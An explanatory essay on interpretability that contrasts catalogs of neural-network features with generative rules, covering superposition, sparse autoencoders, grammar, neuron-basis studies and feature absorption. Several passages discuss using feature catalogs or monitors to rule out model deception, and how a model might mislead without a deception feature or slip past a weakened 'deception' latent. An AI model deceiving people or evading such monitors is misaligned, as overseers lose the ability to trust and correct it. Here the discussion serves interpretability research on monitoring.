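# Explaining a neural network by the rules that produce its features instead of by a list of them

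## What is the difference between listing features and stating the rules that produce them?

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does well on many examples, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Most attempts to explain a trained network list its features, which are the properties it represents, such as a colour or the language of a text, and describe them one at a time. The alternative is to look for a small set of rules that produce many such features, or many combinations of them.

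### Activations, features and circuits

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes on the new list. The list at one layer for one position in the input, such as one word of a text, is called an activation. It is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. When the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, each number is the output of a neuron.

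Asking what each neuron responds to is a natural way to explain a network, but it only works sometimes. Image networks contain neurons that respond to curves and little else, but often a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

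So the field moved from single neurons to directions. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, and the "linear representation hypothesis" holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation x as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is an arrow of length 1 standing for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in this activation. To read off the strength of feature j, one takes the inner product of x with vⱼ: multiply matching coordinates and add. If all the arrows are perpendicular, the answer is exactly aⱼ. If they are only nearly perpendicular, every other active feature adds a little error, which researchers call interference.

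A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it allows some interference between them, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for many more nearly perpendicular ones. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover all five. It kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when most features were present in most inputs, but stored more of them when each feature was usually absent.

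Five arrows spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the inner products are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The toy networks ended with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and subtracting a small constant beforehand can cancel the 0.31s as well. But if two features 144 degrees apart occur together at strength 1, each reads 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

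Directions in superposition outnumber the neurons, so one has to search for them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are the directions in the dictionary, and each f(x) is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, plus a constant, put through a ReLU. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 entries, but they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the network uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in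 some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

There is no agreed definition of "feature". Wattenberg and Viégas find it most helpful to define a feature as a unit of data useful for future computations, which includes properties of the input, intermediate results and properties of the output. A feature also doesn't have to be a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) discusses small networks trained only on clock arithmetic (where 11 + 3 = 2). These networks compute with circular representations, which need two dimensions.

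A list of features leaves out how the network computes one from another. To find that out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together compute something. For example, two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x. One outputs ReLU(x), the other outputs ReLU(−x), and their sum is |x|. Elhage and colleagues showed that toy networks can also hold such circuits in superposition.

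### Nine entries, or six and a rule

Take a network that looks at pictures of one coloured shape. The colour is red, green or blue; the shape is a circle, a square or a triangle. One researcher records the activation for each of the nine pictures and describes nine features: red circle, red square, and so on. This is a catalog, or enumerative explanation, with one description per item. Another researcher describes six features, three colours and three shapes, and adds a rule of combination:

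x(colour, shape) = u(colour) + w(shape)

where u is an arrow for the colour and w an arrow for the shape. This is a generative account. All nine activations follow from it, though it lists none of them.

A catalog of every combination of k attributes with m values each has mᵏ entries. Listing the values separately takes only mk entries, plus a rule for combining them. With two colours and two shapes, both methods take four entries, so the rule adds length without saving any. With five attributes of ten values each, the catalog has 100,000 entries and the list of values has 50.

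The rule also has consequences for pictures that nobody has shown the network. If it holds, then

x(blue, square) = x(blue, circle) + x(red, square) − x(red, circle)

and the same trick works for every other pair. Five pictures (the three red ones and the two remaining circles) are enough to compute the activations for the other four. From a catalog with those five entries, nothing at all follows about the blue square. This is most of the appeal of generative accounts to anyone worried about untested behaviour, and it is also where they can go badly wrong, since the prediction is only as good as the rule.

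The rule may be false of a given network. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways of encoding coloured shapes, with examples borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A network could have one neuron for each pair of colour and shape, separate neurons for colours and for shapes, or an arbitrary pattern over a few neurons for each object. Four on/off neurons have sixteen patterns, enough for nine objects. The rule is true only of the network with separate colour and shape neurons, which represents each object as the sum of a colour feature and a shape feature. For the other two, the nine-entry catalog correctly describes the activations, and a description with six features and a sum is wrong.

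Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of the neurons that should be high when the property is present. In the network with one neuron per pair, a probe for "red" succeeds perfectly because it can add up the three red neurons. Olah argues that this network still shouldn't count as having a "red" feature. The equation for the blue square is a stricter test, and the network fails it because the equation involves four different neurons, so its two sides cannot match.

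The economical code has drawbacks, so training may not favour it. Suppose a later neuron should respond to red circles and blue squares but not to red squares or blue circles. With one neuron per pair, a weighted sum can do this. With separate neurons for colours and shapes, it can't, because any weighted sum gives each colour a score and each shape a score, and the total for the two wanted objects always equals the total for the two unwanted ones. Storage also limits features that combine freely. Each combination needs its own pattern, so m on/off neurons can hold at most m such features, whereas the same neurons have 2ᵐ patterns for objects that never occur together. Olah concludes that composition and superposition compete for the same space, though sparse features allow some of each.

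Adding up features can also fail when a picture contains two shapes. A red square with a blue circle has the same four features as a blue square with a red circle, so a plain sum gives both pictures the same activation. Wattenberg and Viégas use the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. A generative account of such scenes needs a richer rule that includes binding, which means recording which feature belongs to which object.

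### The older model: grammar

Linguists had a version of this argument in the 1950s. Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), gave a toy grammar of English in which an arrow means "rewrite as":

- Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase
- VerbPhrase → Verb NounPhrase
- NounPhrase → *the man*, or *the book*
- Verb → *took*

If we start from "Sentence" and apply the rules until only words remain, we can get "the man took the book" or "the book took the man". The rules produce only four sentences in all, so a list would have done as well. With ten noun phrases and ten verbs, the same rules produce 1,000 sentences from twenty entries. The rules shorten the description more here than they did for the coloured shapes, because the same noun phrases can serve as both subject and object.

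A finite list cannot replace a rule that can apply any number of times. Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) has a diagram with a loop at the word "old", which gives "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on without end. A grammar has to be finite, and English has infinitely many sentences, so no list of sentences can be its grammar. An arbitrary cap on sentence length would make a list possible, but Chomsky counts such a list as a trivial kind of grammar, too complex to be of much use.

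The diagram with the loop belongs to a simple family of grammars that build sentences word by word, with a fixed number of internal states. In the same chapter, Chomsky argued that no grammar in this family can fit English, because English allows "if … then" and "either … or" to nest inside each other without limit. Such a grammar either misses sentences or lets in many strings that are not sentences. A catalog errs mostly by leaving things out, but a generative account can also predict things that don't exist.

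*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) contrasts a "systematic inventory of items" with a "system of generative processes", which is close to the contrast between a catalog of features and a generative account of them. But Chomsky also insists that a generative grammar describes what a speaker knows, without modelling how the speaker produces or understands a sentence. Interpretability researchers usually want a rule that does more than fit a network's outputs, because anyone who hopes to change the network's behaviour needs the rule to describe what happens inside it.

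In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the grammatical argument against neural networks as theories of the mind. They point out that someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and explain it by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If each thought were an unstructured node in a network, there would be no reason for the two abilities to go together.

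Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered an obvious fix, making the roles themselves into features. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. But if the sentence continues "and Bill hates Sally", the enlarged set fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well, since nothing in it links Mary to "loves" rather than "hates". Finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would solve this, but then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as a reason to want symbols with real internal structure. They granted that a network could implement a system of such symbols, but denied that the network would then be an alternative to it.

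Researchers soon offered network models in reply. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) cites work by Pollack, Smolensky and Chalmers, among others, but says it was generally unclear whether the models met the challenge. For present purposes, the inference from systematic behaviour to shared parts is weak because it starts from facts about people. A trained network might handle both sentences about John and the girl because its training text contained plenty of each. The counting argument is strong because any catalog that treats every filled role as a separate feature runs into the same explosion, whatever one thinks about minds.

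### Where the rules might be

"The rules that produce features" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The coloured shapes illustrated rules of combination, which specify the activation for a whole given its parts. We can test such a rule by doing arithmetic on activations, as with the blue square.

Other rules are in the weights, which compute new features from earlier ones. Suppose a layer has colour and shape neurons that output 1 or 0, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(red + circle − 1). It outputs 1 for a red circle and 0 for everything else. Nine neurons of this form give the code with one neuron per pair. The catalog is the right description of the second layer's activations, but one short rule in the weights, "add the colour to the shape and subtract 1", accounts for all nine neurons. Finding that rule requires examining the weights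 or intervening on them, because cataloging the second layer's activations will not reveal it.

A third possibility is that the regularity lies in the network's data and training rather than in the finished network. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store twenty features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense data, the networks kept the top five. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, and the less important ones began to share dimensions first. Someone who knows the features' importance and sparsity can therefore roughly predict which ones such a network will store without looking inside it. For the coloured shapes, the analogous question is which pictures the network was trained on. If every circle in training was red and every red thing was a circle, nothing in the data would separate the two properties,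 and a single "red circle" feature would be enough. Researchers can test this kind of claim by changing the data and training again.

"Enumerative" and "generative" are labels for two tendencies, and most researchers do some of both. Bricken and colleagues describe their dictionary as only a starting point for working out circuits, and they report latents that link up into something like the word-by-word machines in Chomsky's diagrams. Wattenberg and Viégas expect that knowing how a network combines features would help organise the catalogs that SAEs produce. Generative accounts also need lists. The rule for coloured shapes is useless without its six arrows, and Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that the phrase book is a good model of learning vocabulary, since knowing the word "cat" is no help with "deciduous conifer". Counting entries is too crude a way to choose between the two, because a rule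 and each of its exceptions also take space to write down, and for a network with enough exceptions the list would be shorter.

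## How far can a catalog of features go?

Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could one day use a complete catalog of features to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. With every feature listed, researchers could make statements about all of them at once and so rule out certain kinds of circuit. The catalog might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

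### The plan to check everything

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains why a catalog of features might be worth the labor. Machine learning results are usually averages over some set of inputs, whereas "this model will never lie" is a claim about every input, including inputs unlike any that researchers have tried. Nobody can examine all possible inputs, but one could examine every feature in a finite list. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failure.

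Elhage and colleagues would want to show that the features for deceptive behaviour play no part in particular circuits, which would be one step in a safety argument. Searching the list for "deception" and finding nothing would be the wrong check, because a model that represents the world will probably represent bad behaviour too, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel.

Olah also doubts that anyone could understand millions of features one at a time, and hopes that they come in families. Image networks have families of neurons that differ only in some variable, such as the angle or size of what they detect. Some language models have neurons of the form "token X in language Y", where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each family can be generated from one description with blanks to fill in, so the catalog's proponents were also relying on rules to make it readable.

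Researchers first needed a list of features, which superposition made hard to get. Bricken and colleagues tried training networks without superposition, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still had several unrelated meanings, and a toy example shows why. A network has one on/off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. Training penalises the network by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the average penalty is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

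### Longer dictionaries

The remaining option was to search for feature directions in ordinary networks. Elhage and colleagues had warned that this would be a huge job for a large language model. It would require rewriting a table of activations for millions of neurons and billions of tokens in terms of perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture nearly all current language models use. A transformer's neurons sit in MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information from one token to another. To see how much of the MLP layer an SAE had captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the rise in the model's loss, the average of the −ln p penalty. They compared this with the rise from setting the activations to zero. The dictionary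 with 4,096 entries produced a rise 21% as large, so it recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The one with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. In the smaller dictionary, 168 latents never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Bricken and colleagues also expect a long tail, in which each further gain takes more and more features. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that the tail might include features for people who are barely public figures. Language models have information about such people, including several of that paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. In 100 million tokens, a feature for such a person would be active fewer than 100 times, so leaving it out of the dictionary would hardly change the average loss.

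In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers reported an SAE with 34 million latents. The model they studied could still recall facts for which they had found no latent, and they speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features. Long dictionaries are also expensive to check. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting 100,000 latents from their descriptions would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens, and they would have needed to do this for many texts.

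Anthropic's interpretability team no longer prioritizes a full catalog of features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes decomposing models into interpretable components as the team's historical focus. Over the past year the team has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down. Lindsey explains the change mostly by present needs, including the need to find out why models misbehaved in recent incidents.

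### What a complete list would assume

Suppose we had the resources to build a feature dictionary of any size. A large enough one would fully describe a network if everything the network represents had its own direction in activation space and each direction had a meaning that people could understand in isolation. There is good evidence that many of the things a network represents have their own directions, but this falls well short of showing that all of them do. Researchers who doubt that both conditions hold call the combination the "strong feature hypothesis", and they have several objections to it.

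A large catalog of features doesn't necessarily explain the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have one latent for every activation in its training data, each pointing exactly along its own activation. It would reconstruct the data perfectly with only one latent active at a time, so it would get the best possible results for both reconstruction and sparsity. But it would only be a copy of the data, and we couldn't use it to predict anything about new activations.

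Trouble can start long before that limit. Take the network that adds a colour arrow to a shape arrow, and suppose that these arrows have length 1 and are perpendicular. Their sum then has length √2. An SAE with six latents builds the red circle from two of them, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. An SAE with nine latents can use a single "red circle" latent at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The training penalty is on total strength, so it favours the nine-entry dictionary as soon as there is room for one, even though the network itself uses six features and a sum. A longer dictionary can thus be a worse description of the network while scoring better. (Related problems arise when one concept includes another, as "dog" includes "greyhound".)

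Some of a network's variables may also have no meaning outside its own computation. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter so that it stops after the tenth, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could have such a counter, and could even represent it with its own direction. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most, and for a counter those texts might have nothing in common. Readers would have to understand the procedure that uses the counter before they could understand the counter's entry in the catalog.

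A latent with a sensible label may still be hard to understand in isolation. In small language models, some latents help match verbs to singular or plural nouns across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man lost *are* here". Judging by the texts that activate them most strongly, these latents seem to have much more specific meanings. Similarly, knowing that a network has an Arabic feature only begins to explain how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to the alphabet alone or to the grammar as well, and these would require very different circuits.

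The strongest objection to the safety plan draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit representations, such as a number in a spreadsheet cell, and tacit ones, where a system is disposed to behave in a certain way. A chess player probably has some explicit representation of the board. But if every rule also had to be stored explicitly and looked up, the player would need further rules for applying the stored ones, and rules for applying those. At some point there has to be machinery that acts correctly without looking up a rule, and it may move knights correctly without containing any statement of how they move.

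A catalog of features can also miss a system's reasons and goals. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search through possible continuations favoured it. Some number in the program records which move was favoured, but the program may not record the reasons anywhere. Animals behave much as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but few of them represent that aim. If a model's deceptiveness were like this, the model could mislead people without having a feature for deception, and a search through the catalog would not reveal the deceptiveness.

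None of this shows that language models work this way. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code wrapped around a network, and a literal tree search in the weights of a language model would be surprising. The objections also matter little to someone who only wants to find some dangerous features, since many features clearly have directions. But the plan was to rule things out, which requires a reason to think the list is missing nothing important, and a long run of successful entries doesn't provide that reason.

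### Good labels for untrained networks

Another problem concerns the latents that SAEs do find. Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its labels predict where its latents are active. They show a language model some texts in which a latent is active and ask it for a label. Then they show it more texts with some tokens marked and ask whether those are the tokens one would expect from the label. If the answers are mostly right, they consider the latent interpretable.

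Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models and tested 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores of the original and randomised versions overlapped, but the randomised version of the smallest model scored relatively low. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels worked hardly better than chance.

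A network with random weights still receives the same vector for the same token, so its activations carry a lot of information about which token came in. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the randomised models tended to fire on one token or a handful. For such a latent, a label like "fires on the word *nature*" is correct and easy to test. Latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but not in the randomised ones, which suggests that the trained models' later layers have more abstract features.

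Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and they want researchers to routinely report results for a randomised network as well. They accept that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reached a compatible result by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the latents they then found responded to single tokens, and they could make little sense of the others, so they concluded that training does add structure. A high average score doesn't show that a catalog mainly describes learned computation, because most of its labels may be accurate even if its entries mainly reflect patterns in the text.

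### The network's own neurons as the list

An SAE's designer chooses how many entries it has, but a network has a fixed number of neurons. If neurons were understandable, the catalog would be finite, and nobody would need to train a second network to get it. Several groups revisited this possibility in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), went further and argued that early image networks seemed muddled because of their architecture and weak tools.

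Going through every neuron is practical. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online project, did so for the 442,368 MLP neurons of the language model Qwen3-8B, pushing each one up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 identified the model as someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the reply identified it as a smallpox virus. The results cover only this one prompt, and another AI model labelled the replies without any human check.

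*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the fullest case for neurons. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide most of their neurons into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A neuron in this model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did have several.

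AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and substitute the values the description predicted. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

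Bricken and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2023. One of them scored neurons and SAE latents for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents. The two studies used very different networks, but they also chose activations differently. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range from weak to strong, because many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one if you look just at their strongest examples. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the extremes, and answer this concern by arguing that the model barely uses the rest.

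That is a good answer for ordinary predictions. It is weaker for the safety plan, because a small change in average loss can hide a large change in something rare. Suppose some behaviour occurs on one token in 100,000 and depends entirely on weak activations. Deleting those activations might raise the loss by 10 on each of those tokens, which would ruin the behaviour, but the average loss would rise by only 0.0001.

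*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, addresses three older objections to neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. It examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

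Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. Although a neuron rarely contributes unrelated concepts at once, it can still serve unrelated facts on different occasions. A reader who finds the entry "John" in a catalog of neurons won't learn which John is involved without following the circuit.

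Neurons already have some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

The sparsity result needs more qualification because it comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, researchers who post as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The model that Tigges and colleagues used has a shared expert that is always on, which they had left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons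 instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, each neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to that neuron's expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether any of these methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

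In dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The other three dense families showed smaller rises:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
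| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Cataloging them all is feasible, and the catalog would be much shorter than a dictionary of 34 million latents. But a full account of how the model predicts one token, at this level of accuracy, would involve 286,000 of these neurons and the connections between them. Nobody could follow that without some way of grouping the neurons or stating what many of them have in common.

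## What happens to a catalog when concepts form hierarchies?

Hierarchies tend to damage a catalog of features that comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because the training penalty discourages a general latent and a specific one from being active together. Hierarchies ought to help instead. Greyhounds are dogs and dogs are animals, so someone who knows what a network does with animals already knows something about what it does with greyhounds.

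### Why the animal latent goes quiet on dogs

Suppose a network represents every animal with an arrow a, and adds a second arrow d if the animal is a dog. The arrows have length 1 and are perpendicular. A dog's activation is then a + d, and for simplicity any other animal's is a.

The dictionary we would like has one latent for each arrow. On a dog, both are active at strength 1, so the total strength is 2. There is a cheaper arrangement with the same number of latents. Let the dog latent's direction be a + d, and let the animal latent measure (a − d) · x instead of a · x. For other animals nothing changes, since (a − d) · a = 1. For a dog, the animal latent reads

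(a − d) · (a + d) = 1 − 1 = 0

and the dog latent rebuilds the whole activation alone, at strength 1. (If dictionary arrows must have length 1, one latent is still cheaper than two, as with the red circle.) Both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty decides between them. It favours the dictionary whose "animal" latent really means "animal, unless it's a dog".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They prove that it always lowers the penalty in this kind of set-up, and that partial absorption lowers it proportionately, so training can reach full absorption in small steps. In their simplest experiment, the parent feature was present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. The average penalty for the pair is 0.30 without absorption (0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) and 0.25 with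 it, and the trained SAE's parent latent did not activate whenever the child was present. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them.

The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict for this to happen. In another run, 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent, and the parent latent still dropped from strength 1 to 0.67 when both features were present.

Splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE, is a milder problem than absorption. For example, one dictionary has separate latents for tokens starting with capital L and with lower-case l. Both labels are accurate, and a reader can recombine the latents. With absorption, a latent's label is wrong about some cases, and a reader can't identify those cases from the texts that activate the latent most strongly. Some researchers hope to avoid splitting by decomposing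 the network's weights into parameter components instead.

### The word "short"

Testing for absorption in a language model requires a concept whose correct label is known for every token, so Chanin and colleagues chose spelling. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to name the first letter of a word. They then compared linear probes for each letter with latents from published SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes at identifying first letters.

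Latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it activated on every S-word and nothing else. But it did not activate on the token "short", even though the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 activated there instead, and it appeared to represent just the word "short".

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. (The cosine is the inner product of two vectors after both are rescaled to length 1.) But the "short" latent was about five times as active as the main latent normally is, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along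 the probe's, switching it off had little effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the catalog entry for the word "short".

They then tested hundreds of SAEs, including some they trained on two other models, and found the same pattern in every one. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. The count is conservative because it includes a token only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly supplies the information about the letter instead. It also stops at layer 17, because in later layers the model has already moved that information to another position.

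First letters are an extreme case, because a token's identity completely determines its first letter. Few of the concepts that matter for safety have such tidy subtypes. But the experiment with the looser hierarchy suggests that a common subtype of deception could at least weaken a "deception" latent in exactly the cases where a monitor needs it. The problem comes from a penalty in the SAE's training, not from the network, so there is no reason to expect it in the same form in a catalog of neurons.

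### Entries made of other entries

Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a vector, so one can train a second SAE on the entries of the first. Chanin and colleagues report that Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues did this in 2024 and could break a latent for "Einstein" into pieces such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) and found that the latents of a large SAE often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

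The third piece of the Einstein latent looks like a result of absorption. The name always starts with E, so if the latent had absorbed the first-letter direction, the second SAE would find that direction in it. Chanin and colleagues hope that extensions of this method could repair absorbed latents.

These results are evidence against the expectation that dictionaries would converge on a set of basic units as they grew, but they don't establish what the basic units are. The second SAE also has to use few entries at a time, so its pieces may have the same faults as the originals. Researchers can split "Einstein" into parts, but this doesn't show that the network ever does. Showing that would require finding a later computation that uses the "German" part and ignores the rest.

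### A geometry for hierarchies

The hierarchy complicates a catalog, but if it has a regular form in the network, it could also be the kind of rule that a generative account needs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive such a form from what a concept's direction should do.

At the last step of a language model, each token y has a vector g(y) and a probability proportional to exp(x · g(y)), where x is the final activation. Adding a vector v to x changes the log-odds between two tokens y and z by v · (g(y) − g(z)). If v stands for "animal" and nothing else, adding it should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats. So v must have the same inner product with the vectors for "dog", "cat" and every other animal word.

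In a two-dimensional example, "dog" is at (1, 0), "cat" is at (0, 1), and "animal" is at (½, ½), which has an inner product of ½ with both. The step from "animal" to "dog" is (½, −½), which is perpendicular to "animal" because their inner product is ¼ − ¼ = 0. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, if concepts have exact representations of this kind, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus an offset perpendicular to the parent. The difference between two siblings is also perpendicular to the parent, so moving from "dog" to "cat" doesn't change the inner product with "animal". Sibling categories sit at the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

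They tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. From it they took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's arrow from 70% of its words. The remaining words scored close to 1 on that arrow, as they should, and random words scored close to 0.

Adding the arrow that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. Individual reptile–mammal pairs did shift, with a standard deviation of 1.2. These changes depend only on the token arrows and are the same for any text, so they describe the model's output layer and give little evidence of how earlier layers use the hierarchy.

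### Nonsense categories pass too

Two critical posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and the longer *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with categories of random words and again found perpendicular arrows and simplices. The longer post found them even with untrained token arrows. It attributes these results to the number of dimensions (two random arrows in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 0.02) and to a preparatory step called whitening, which rescales the token arrows so that they vary equally in all directions.

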